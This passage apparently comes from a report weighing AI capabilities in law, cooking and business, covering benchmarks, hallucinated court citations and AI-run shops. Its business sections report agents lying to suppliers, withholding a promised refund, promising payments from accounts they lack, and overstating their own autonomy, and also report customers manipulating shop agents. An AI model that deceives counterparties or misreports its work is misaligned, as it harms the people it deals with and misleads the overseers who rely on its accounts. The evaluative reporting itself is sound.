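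Two outside firms run separate versions of Harvey's test on 120 assignments that Harvey hasn't published. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also gives no credit for work containing a material hallucination (a false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point). Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* doesn't have this rule. The table shows the highest score on each test.

| Test | Best system | Fully correct | Individual requirements met |
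|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench, original study | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% (weighted by importance) |
| Harvey's assignments, Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Harvey's assignments, Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |

The results don't include scores for lawyers, so we can't tell how far the agents fall short of them. Harvey's published assignments average about 60 requirements each. A lawyer who had a 99% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would meet all of them on only about 55% of such assignments. But the agents' failures are not all trivial, since models in the original study of Legal Research Bench missed at least one of the most important requirements on 29.5% of the questions.

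Scores are rising quickly, and by 5 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 55.8% on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*. GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.4%, below the 48.1% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's launch page, however, Niko Grupen, who leads applied research at the vendor Harvey, said that Astra was a marked improvement on Sol in complex legal tasks and spotted unsupported assumptions as a careful lawyer would. Artificial Analysis's figures partly support him, since Astra averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per assignment, but it completed just 8.6% of the assignments. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described such systems as already very useful if an experienced lawyer supervises them.

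The harness also affects results in law. Astra for Law combines GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and research instructions. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports that the system's score on Legal Research Bench rose from about 46% to 53.8% in less than two months. OpenAI also enlarged the search index by more than a third in that time, so some of the gain may have come from the index rather than better reasoning.

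### One research memorandum, step by step

For example, one published question from Legal Research Bench concerns a Virginia haulage company that chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A financing company bought the trailers and leased them to the haulier for 60 months, with payment required whatever happened. Four months after delivery, the refrigeration failed. The manufacturer agreed to repair the trailers under its warranty but then went bankrupt. The haulier has stopped paying and wants to know whether it is allowed to do so, and whether the financing company is responsible for the defects.

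A lawyer would begin by finding the applicable law, here Virginia's version of a standard code on leases. Agents do this far better with search tools than from memory. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 got only 8.7% of the benchmark's questions fully right, so most of its success depended on finding and reading sources, which a bar exam doesn't test. But more searching doesn't guarantee a better answer. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 used its tools 174 times and met all 12 requirements but got no credit because it cited no sources.

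The lawyer then has to check that the law still holds, because a legislature may have amended a statute or a later court may have overruled a case. Drozdov and colleagues found that models gave fully correct answers to 28.7% of the questions that depend on this check, close to the 27.2% average for all questions. Checking whether a rule is still in force doesn't seem to be a special weakness. In another 4.3% of all attempts, the answer met every requirement but had an invalid link or cited a page that didn't contain the claimed source.

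The next step is to apply the law to the facts. The lease counts as a "finance lease" because the financing company didn't choose or supply the trailers, bought them in order to lease them, and gave the haulier a copy of the purchase contract before the haulier signed. Under Virginia law, once the haulier accepted the trailers, it had to keep paying regardless of their condition, and the financing company isn't responsible for the defects. Five of the 13 models got full marks. Opus 4.8 cited eight valid sources but missed one requirement.

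Every model did worse on questions where authorities conflict or several sets of rules interact. The models got 20.4% of these questions fully right, compared with 29.9% of the others. Results also varied widely by field, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law, so a lawyer can't assume that a model that is good at health regulation will handle a custody dispute equally well.

Finally, the lawyer has to advise the client. The haulier owes $264,000 over the full lease for two trailers that don't work. It could pay for repairs, negotiate with the financing company or claim against the bankrupt manufacturer. The best choice depends on how much cash the haulier has, how badly it needs the trailers, and how much risk its owners will accept. Legal Research Bench doesn't test this judgement because its questions need answers that attorneys can agree on, so its scores don't show whether models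 can advise a client well.

Long answers can also make advice harder to use. The attorneys' reference answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged about 2,320. A lawyer supervising the model has to read the whole answer, including explanations of points that nobody disputes.

### Invented citations in court

The best-known legal failures of LLMs are court filings citing cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit against an airline, two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six invented decisions. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

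Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a worldwide database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few cases in which nobody confirmed using AI. According to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor, the database grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 by 10 October, an increase of about five a day. The October total included 1,492 cases in the United States.

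We can't work out from these numbers how often LLMs invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. If the total were 100,000, the listed cases would be about 2%, but if it were 10 million, about 0.02%. Some inventions go unnoticed, so even the number of incidents is uncertain. The growth could come from more people using AI, courts getting better at catching mistakes, or both.

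The database also provides little evidence about the newest models. Some entries list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and "ChatGPT" alone doesn't identify a model. Many of the litigants were representing themselves and may have used a free or outdated product. In every case, someone also submitted the material without checking it properly, so the database records both human and AI failures.

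A legal argument can be right even when a citation supporting it is invented. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) reports Charlotin's comment that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. A model can therefore find a sound argument and invent the support for it, so hallucination is poor evidence that the model doesn't understand the law at all. It is still a serious fault in a document meant to show a judge where the law comes from.

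### Whether lawyers make the same mistakes

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models hallucinate by pointing out that people have false memories. Vals AI's study partly supports this reply, since lawyers working without AI also gave many wrong answers, with an accuracy of 71%. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) claims that Vincent AI hallucinated less than the law students in the 2025 trial, but vLex sells Vincent, so this is a vendor's reading of the results.

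The errors can differ in kind, though. A lawyer with a false memory might confuse two cases or get a date wrong. In *Mata*, ChatGPT invented case names, quotations and eventually whole opinions. If a lawyer had done the same, we would suspect fraud before bad memory.

A stronger objection is that lawyers can tell when they need to check. Suppose a lawyer and a model each produce 100 citations from memory and get ten wrong. The lawyer has doubts about 20 citations, including eight of the wrong ones, so looking up those 20 leaves only two errors. If the model presents all 100 with equal confidence, someone has to check 80 to leave an average of two errors. The numbers are invented, but they show how a lawyer and a model with the same error rate can need very different amounts of supervision.

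The objection is plausible but largely untested, since we don't know how well real lawyers or current models would do on such a test. The lawyers in *Mata* failed to check when they should have, but they were relying on a machine's output, not their own memory. A lawyer may be good at noticing when a half-remembered case needs checking and still be fooled by a complete, professional-looking citation. Drozdov and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether agents admit uncertainty, ask for clarification or refer a question to a person at the right time.

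A model doesn't need a sense of doubt if its harness checks every citation automatically. Lawyers also check their work with databases and colleagues rather than relying on instinct alone. Hallucination rates now vary widely between models. The figures from Artificial Analysis imply about four material hallucinations across 120 assignments for Astra for Law, 90 for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting and about 200 for Muse Spark 1.3. Yet Muse Spark met 96.0% of the individual requirements, slightly more than Astra for Law, so a model's work can be thorough and still mislead the reader.

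Even with so few hallucinations, Astra for Law failed to complete almost four-fifths of the assignments, mostly because it omitted or got wrong something the assignment required. Omissions are especially hard to catch. A supervising lawyer can check that every case in a memo supports the argument, but may have to redo much of the research to find an exception the memo never mentions.

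## Cooking: recipes, advice and physical skill

Saying that a machine can cook may mean that it knows about food, can guide a person at the stove, or can make the meal. People don't always have all three abilities either. A retired chef with arthritis can teach an apprentice to make a sauce he can no longer whisk himself. A fast-food cook may make one dish perfectly but not know how to adapt it for a customer with an allergy. There is much less evidence on each of these abilities than on code or law.

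### Recipes on the page and on the plate

The best test of a recipe is to cook it and serve it to people who don't know who wrote it. Few researchers have done this with recipes from LLMs. A team at Utah State University showed people recipe blogs written by students and others written by AI imitating the students' style. Gilbert reports in *Stirring Up Trouble* that readers rated the two sets similarly for ease, time and use of common ingredients. In *Cooking Up Creativity* (2025), 48 paid participants rated recipes after reading short summaries, with the full text available. *Losses that Cook* (2026) relied on three volunteers the researchers knew (a home cook, a pastry chef and a baker), who compared the written recipes.

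Readers can't easily tell from a recipe how the food will turn out, though they can spot a missing ingredient. Dan Souza of America's Test Kitchen, which develops recipes, chose cookies for a contest with ChatGPT because small changes to their ingredients make "pretty massive differences", according to WKAR's *Can AI make better chocolate chip cookie recipes than humans?* (2024).

The Spoon reports that the recipe site World of Vegan cooked about 100 of ChatGPT's recipes and found only one appetising, a recipe for cauliflower tacos. The instructions for a scalloped potato dish were out of order, and its sauce was pungent. But World of Vegan competes with ChatGPT for readers, and it didn't cook human recipes for comparison. The trial also seems to date from ChatGPT's early days, so its 1% success rate is a poor guide to current models.

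The most careful tasting involved a different kind of AI. *Generative artificial intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers* (Tac, Gardner and Kuhl, 2026) describes a model trained on 2,216 burger recipes to learn which ingredients go together and in what amounts. Unlike an LLM, it doesn't write instructions, so people had to supply the cooking method. The researchers generated a large number of recipes, picked five, and served them to 101 people in a restaurant alongside a Big Mac, without saying which was which. Two of the burgers were picked for taste. Both scored higher than the Big Mac on flavour, and one scored 5.7 for overall liking, against the Big Mac's 5.3. A bean burger picked for nutrition scored only 3.8 for overall liking, and many tasters called it dry or bland.

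Written recipes evidently contain enough information about human taste for a machine to design a good burger without tasting one. But a system that designs only burgers is as narrow as Deep Blue, and its success doesn't show that an LLM could do the same.

LLMs are poor substitutes for tasters. When a food scientist at the University of Illinois asked ChatGPT to evaluate 15 brownie formulations, including some with fish oil or worm meal, it scored every one between 8.5 and 9.5 out of 10, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Science takes a shot at your afternoon pick-me-up*. *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies* suggests that the high scores may come from the model's training data, since most writing about food is favourable.

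A model can also produce a good recipe by copying one. In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) examined 20 recipes by the LLM Mixtral and sorted the ingredients and steps into those it could have copied from the web, its own combinations, and nonsense. They found signs that it relied heavily on memorised material. This doesn't make the recipes less useful to a cook, but it makes them weaker evidence that the model could handle an unusual request.

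Substituting an ingredient is a better test of that. In *Large Language Models for Ingredient Substitution in Food Recipes* (2024), the best version of a small model that the researchers had trained further for the task gave the recorded substitute as its first answer 22% of the time. Some of its other answers may also have worked. A cook without buttermilk can use thinned yoghurt or milk with lemon juice, but a model that suggests one gets no credit if the recorded answer is the other.

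No one seems to have published an error rate for language models scaling recipes up or down, which takes more than multiplication. If a cook doubles the ingredients for a cake made in a round 20 cm tin, the new tin needs to be about 28 cm across, because keeping the same depth requires twice the area, or √2 times the diameter. In the old tin, the batter would be twice as deep, and the edges would probably dry out before the middle was done. A good test would check whether the model mentions the tin when asked only about the ingredients.

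### Allergies and food safety

The most widely cited figure on allergens comes from an early study by Niszczota and Rybicka, who asked ChatGPT for diets for people with food allergies. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition Research*, 4 of the 56 diets contained the allergen. One nut-free diet included almond milk, according to *Large language models in clinical nutrition*. If the 7% rate applied independently to every diet, someone who followed ten of them would have about a 52% chance of encountering the allergen. Current models may do much better, but a review from September 2026, *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, still cites this study as evidence of the risk.

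*Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* covers chatbots' meal plans for patients with kidney failure, who have to restrict what they eat. Three reviewers found no hallucinations, but 70% of Claude's responses and 52% of ChatGPT's described at least one dish incompletely, for example by recommending a Spanish flan without listing its ingredients. The figures for Gemini and Llama were 20% and 22%. Errors of all kinds were about twice as frequent when the patient wanted a particular cuisine, such as Thai or French.

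*Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* reports that 76% to 90% of answers to general questions about vegetarian and vegan nutrition were safe, depending on the chatbot. Five raters judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The differences between chatbots could have been due to chance. Even the best chatbot gave a potentially unsafe answer about one time in ten.

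Demirsoy and Dikici (2026), in *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions*, asked several AI systems the 15 most-searched questions about food poisoning. Experts rated GPT-4o and DeepSeek much higher than the AI summaries in Google's search results. The experts' scales measured qualities such as clarity, balance and scope, but a clear, balanced answer can still be wrong.

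Human recipes also leave out safety information. *Evaluating food safety risk messages in popular cookbooks* examined 1,497 recipes that used raw meat, poultry, seafood or eggs, and only 123 of them (8.2%) gave the temperature the food should reach. All the recipes came from books on the *New York Times* bestseller lists, according to NC State University. A model that leaves out the temperature is therefore making the same omission as most of these recipes. By contrast, a dietitian would rarely make the mistake of putting almond milk in a nut-free diet.

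### Rescuing a split sauce

Suppose a cook asks an LLM how to fix a split hollandaise, a warm sauce of butter, egg yolks and lemon juice. In a good hollandaise, the yolks keep tiny drops of butter suspended in a little water. If the cook adds the butter too quickly or the sauce gets too hot, the drops merge and the fat separates. The usual remedy is to whisk a fresh yolk with a spoonful of warm water in a clean bowl, then whisk in the split sauce a little at a time. Cookbooks explain this, so a model can learn it from text.

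But the remedy won't restore a smooth sauce if the egg has scrambled, so the cook has to find out what went wrong.

| Question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|
| Why do sauces split, and how can a cook rescue one? | Text |
| Has the fat separated, or has the egg scrambled? | Sight; a clear photograph may be enough |
| Is the bowl too hot? | Touch, or a thermometer |
| Has the butter burnt? | Smell or taste, and sometimes sight |
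| Is the sauce thickening again? | Sight, and the resistance felt through the whisk |

The cook can supply much of this information in words. A model may not need a picture if it first gets the cook to say whether the sauce is oily or grainy. But a beginner may not know what a grainy sauce looks like, or may not realise that the heat is too high until the eggs have set. An experienced cook standing nearby would turn the heat down before the beginner thought to ask.

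### Watching someone cook

*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could step in like this without being asked, using videos of people doing practical tasks, 23.4% of them cooking. At each test point, the model received the last 60 seconds of video and the conversation so far. It then had to stay silent, give the next instruction, confirm that a step was complete, or point out a mistake and explain how to fix it.

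None of the models was a reliable coach. Liu and colleagues considered Gemini 3 Pro the best balanced. It wrongly stayed silent at 22% of all test points and rightly spoke at 41.5%, so it missed about a third of the occasions when it should have spoken. (The paper describes the 22% as the share of needed interventions it missed, but it is a share of all test points.) It also spoke at about half of the points where it should have stayed silent. It scored 33 out of 100 for routine instructions but only 20 for pointing out errors and 23 for corrections.

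In one video, someone is making a pizza in a mug and reaches for the sauce. The reference answer is a warning to use marinara, not salsa. GPT-5.2's answer was to spread on some pizza sauce, which would not have alerted a cook holding the wrong jar. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer specified marinara, but as an ordinary next step rather than a warning. The answer from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was to start the microwave.

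Some of the low scores may be unfair to the models. An LLM wrote the reference conversations from existing notes on the videos, and some of the interventions it wrote are unconvincing. Earlier in the pizza video, for example, the reference answer is an instruction to use a clean, dry measuring spoon, which many human teachers wouldn't bother to mention. The comparison doesn't include human coaches, so we don't know how often they would disagree with the references.

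In another respect the test was too easy, because the models received a correct record of the conversation before each test point. When Gemini 3 Pro had to rely on its own earlier remarks instead, in a sample of 100 videos, it wrongly stayed silent at 36% of the test points, up from 23%. The scores also combine cooking with other activities, and newer models may do better.

*Post-Training VLMs for Video Mistake Detection* (2026) uses a simpler format. The model gets a short clip and the correct instruction, and has to decide whether they match. The question lists the possible kinds of mistake, such as errors of timing, temperature or measurement. A good score would show that a model can recognise a mistake when told to look for one, which is only part of what someone cooking needs.

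### Robots in the kitchen

A model needs a robot to prepare food. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs the robot's movements. Homes are difficult for these models because, as *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out, they contain a huge variety of unfamiliar objects, and household tasks require long sequences of actions.

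*Vela* (2026) tested whether a two-armed robot on wheels could make an egg cake. The researchers set out the batter, ingredients and tools beforehand and divided the job into four stages. In the first, the robot had to pour a ladle of batter into the pan and put the ladle back. It succeeded at 67.5% of the stages on average. If each stage had that chance of success, independent of the others, the robot would complete all four about 21% of the time.

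Robots also have some success at cleaning up. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a success rate of 86.6% for clearing a table, but this comes from only ten attempts, with a third of a point for each of three steps. That score matches completing 26 of the 30 steps, so the robot may have finished the whole job in as few as six attempts.

Robots are less likely to finish longer jobs. In *Long-VLA* (2025), a robot sorting objects completed eight tasks in a row nearly 25% of the time, which corresponds to a success rate of about 84% per task. Cooking often takes far more than eight actions. The dishes in *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for cooking plans, require 26.6 on average. A robot that got each action right 95% of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes would complete a dish of that length about a quarter of the time.

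The researchers who built these systems measured the success rates themselves, on tasks they had chosen. There don't seem to be any independent success rates for robots cooking whole meals in ordinary homes. A company's video of a robot making dinner wouldn't establish a success rate unless it also showed how many attempts had failed.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Chen and colleagues would not count a robot's failures against an LLM. They consider it an anthropocentric bias to require a body for intelligence. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

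Hawking's life shows that someone can lose almost all movement and remain brilliant, but he grew up with a normally working body, so his case doesn't show that intelligence can develop without a body. The alien would be a better example, but it is imaginary, so it shows only what we would be willing to call intelligent.

On Daily Nous, Will Conner objects, as he did to the oracle example, that this is not yet general intelligence. He also rejects the charge of bias, since many people who think bodies matter also call some molluscs intelligent. He takes their argument to be that a generally intelligent system must receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. But a coding agent already does this with the programs it runs, so a system can meet this requirement without a body.

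Daniel Story objects that a definition based on human abilities can't leave out the physical ones. Chen and colleagues can reply that their definition covers only *cognitive* tasks. This reply works if we can separate cognitive tasks from physical ones, which Melanie Mitchell doubts. Frying onions until they are soft, for example, involves moving a spoon, but also judging their colour, anticipating when they will burn and adjusting the heat.

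Chen and colleagues could answer that judgement is separable from movement, because a paralysed chef can direct someone else through all of this. That is a good answer, but it makes watching the pan and knowing when to act cognitive tasks. Poor results on GuideMe then count against a model's generality, even if its lack of hands doesn't.

### The coffee test

To pass Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in a stranger's home, a machine has to find the kitchen, recognise the coffee maker, work out how to use it, and locate the coffee, water and a mug. The home has to be unfamiliar so that engineers can't program in the position of every object. A robot arm that serves coffee in a café where everything has a fixed place would not pass.

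Most of the definitions discussed earlier don't require passing this test. Chen and colleagues, Morris and colleagues, and Mollick all define AGI by work that doesn't need a body, and Hendrycks and colleagues test vision but not the ability to handle objects. OpenAI's charter might require it, if physical jobs count. A definition that covers everything people can do would require it. Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would need much more skilled robots.

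Passing would not show general intelligence, since a robot trained in thousands of kitchens might make coffee anywhere and still be unable to boil an egg. A paralysed person would fail, so failing would not rule it out either. Firestone advises giving people and machines the same limits, which suggests a fairer version for LLMs. Someone who has never made coffee could wear a camera and follow spoken instructions, from a model in some trials and from a human expert in others. Neither instructor would need to handle anything, but both would have to notice mistakes, such as the person picking up the salt instead of the sugar.

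## Business planning: writing a plan and running a business

Lacking a body matters less in running a business than in cooking, because a shop manager can leave the lifting and stacking to staff, but slow feedback matters more. A cook sees within minutes that a sauce has split, while a manager who orders the wrong stock in April may not find out until summer, after paying months of rent and making hundreds of other decisions. Someone who only writes the plan doesn't face this problem, because the plan is finished before any results come in.

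### A business that stopped before launch

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He describes the experiment in One Useful Thing. The model screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service for people who sell equipment to local governments. It would tell them which park and water projects a government was funding or designing, before the government invited bids. To produce the first issues, Fable read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. It also compiled files on the age and purchase price of what cities already owned, and wrote a marketing plan with proposed prices.

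Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and often evaluates business plans, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in this one at the end of a semester. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

The model then began to set up scheduled tasks and prompted Mollick for permission to send public-records requests to local governments. He told it to build a demonstration instead, because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them nothing good in return. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet, and he didn't know how the model would handle sales and marketing.

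His comparison with MBA students is informal because he knew who had written the plan and did not grade it alongside students' plans. Launching the business would also have been a weak test of the 20% to 40% estimate, since the business would probably have failed even if the estimate was right.

Mollick suspects that he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. Three hours a week comes to 156 hours a year, while his original instruction allowed only four hours a year. He concludes that if AGI means consistently running a business independently, we probably don't have it yet, though he would also question a person who promised him $20,000 in return for 20 minutes a month.

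### Plans and ideas that judges rated blind

Several experiments have avoided the weakness in Mollick's comparison by hiding who wrote what. In *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen* (2023), Karan Girotra and colleagues collected 200 ideas for products for students from a university course and another 200 from GPT-4, then asked potential customers how likely they were to buy each one. The average likelihood was about 40% for the students' ideas and 47% for GPT-4's, or 49% when the researchers had shown the model examples of good ideas. GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas.

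*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) compared business proposals for reusing materials and reducing waste from entrants to an open contest with proposals from people working with GPT-4. The 300 judges found the human proposals more novel, but rated the GPT-4 proposals higher for financial value, environmental value and overall quality. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Felipe Csaszar and colleagues (2024) used data from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and concluded that LLMs could already write and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

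So even models from 2023 could write proposals that people found as good as human ones. But all three studies measured opinions of a document. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si and colleagues, 2025), a study of academic research, suggests that such opinions can change a lot once an idea is carried out. It assigned 43 experts to carry out research ideas from either people or an LLM, and reviewers then judged the finished projects. Scores for the LLM's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas, which erased the lead the LLM's ideas had when reviewers judged only the written proposals. Businesses may differ from research projects, but a business plan that reads well can also have hidden weaknesses, such as assuming that customers will answer a cold email.

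### Advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a randomised trial by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, measured how businesses performed rather than what judges thought of plans. In the five-month trial, some of the 640 Kenyan small-business owners could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help on WhatsApp, and the rest received a standard business guide.

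On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial did just over 15% better with the adviser, while those that had been struggling did about 8% worse. If the two groups were equal in size, these effects would average to a gain of about 3.5%, which is hard to detect when small businesses' earnings vary so much from month to month.

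Both groups asked for about the same amount of advice, so the difference did not arise because weaker owners ignored the tool. The researchers' exploratory analysis of the messages suggests that struggling owners asked about much harder problems. Good advice on wording an advertisement can help immediately, but a business with too few customers may need a different product or location, and a general answer on WhatsApp could easily make things worse.

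The trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so it is a poor guide to the advice Fable 5.2 would give. It is still better designed than most newer studies because it had a control group and measured financial results. It also shows that an adviser's value depends partly on the person choosing which suggestions to follow. An agent running a business alone has to make that choice itself.

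### A simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can run a business over a long period. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, published it in 2025. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It can search the web, email suppliers and keep notes, and it directs a second agent that stocks the machine, collects cash and sets prices. Each task is simple, but it is hard to keep doing them all sensibly for months of simulated time.

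Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended below the starting $500. In bad runs, models typically treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, tried to stock the missing goods and then strayed further and further from the task. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then tried to report the next $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the model's context filled up, so a larger context would probably not have prevented them.

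A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a full simulated year. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, far more than earlier models, but the company estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it then chose not to pay. A real shop that did this might make more money for a while and then lose its customers or be sued.

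### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs tested the idea in the real world with Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. It could search the web, take notes, change prices, and message customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and did other physical work when the agent asked.

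The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, but it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It told customers to send money to an account that did not exist, and once claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Customers also talked it into discounts, and an IntuitionLabs overview of the project attributes the early losses partly to a discount scheme. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

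In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better records of stock and costs, a customer database and stricter procedures. A second agent acted as chief executive, and a third designed merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to simple procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. The chief executive agent helped little, because it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The shop agent considered a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price, until someone pointed out that US law prohibits such contracts.

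Such improvements did not protect the agents from determined customers. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated another of these machines into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had already called its agents "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". The agents used tools effectively and handled small tasks well, but they struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened.

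### The shop in San Francisco

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the office experiment led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. The best documented is Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also had email, a phone line and security cameras. Luna initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

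Luna handled much of the opening without help. It chose the stock, haggled with suppliers, bought the internet service and arranged rubbish collection, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, which quotes NBC News. It also found painters, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. At the opening, it predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told reporters this was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

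The founders were right, but reports of how much the shop lost are inconsistent. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was "down $62,000" after four months. But an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot visited in September and found that about $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. The newsletter LobsterBlog, citing *TIME*, gives the balance after five months as $61,186, which would be a loss of $38,814. Most likely, someone mistook the money remaining for the money lost.

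The balance probably understates the full cost, though. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports about $20,000 in revenue over the five months and a bill of about $20,000 for using the AI model. The rent is $7,500 a month.

| Item, first five months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 |
| Revenue | +$20,000 |
| Rent | −$37,500 |
| Use of the AI model | −$20,000 |
| What would be left with no other costs | $62,500 |
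| Reported balance | $61,186 |

If all these items went through Luna's account, only about $1,300 would remain for stock, wages and decorating. That is too little to run a shop with paid staff, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs separately. Staff earn $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). One person working 40 hours a week at the lower rate would cost about $19,000 over the period, bringing the loss to about $57,000 before counting stock. The shop may have lost $62,000 or more, but the reported balance doesn't show it.

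The shop's basic problem was low sales. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The shop took in $20,000 over five months, or about $130 a day.

The stock helps to explain why. A *New York Times* reporter who visited in April found empty front windows, no price tags and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25. It ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop, Spider's Web reports.

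As a manager, Luna was lenient and forgetful. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. It excused all 27 late arrivals. When an employee forgot her credit card and asked for an advance on her wages, Luna offered to send the money from a payment account it didn't have, much as Claudius had done a year earlier. It also posted one employee's salary where the others could see it.

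*A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) reports that in August Luna became the first AI boss to fire a person, as far as Andon Labs knew. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after the company asked it to look for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. LobsterBlog, again citing *TIME*, adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning and switched to dismissal after a human manager made clear he wanted that outcome. If so, the firing is hardly evidence of the agent's own judgement.

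A newer model did not fix the problem. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), which draws on the company's blog. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Petersson sees a persistent weakness in AI agents: they often don't act unless someone prompts them. He still expects AI to run whole companies eventually.

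The amount of human help is hard to measure. Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and formally employs the staff, who do all the physical work. Early in the experiment, Luna, the AI agent, claimed in *On Running a Real Business* to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to refer problems such as broken tools to the company. The employees describe something different. According to Slashdot, one of them, Felix, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. A colleague told the *New York Times* that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

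The losses alone are weak evidence against the model, because many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and nobody gave a human manager the same lease and budget for comparison. The forgotten policy and the unstaffed days are stronger evidence, since a competent manager would be unlikely to make such mistakes so often.

The experiment continued with better models. A December photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows the shop's tablet running Claude Fable 5.2, the model that wrote Mollick's plan. The screen displays an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If this is a balance, the losses had continued, but it could equally be total sales.

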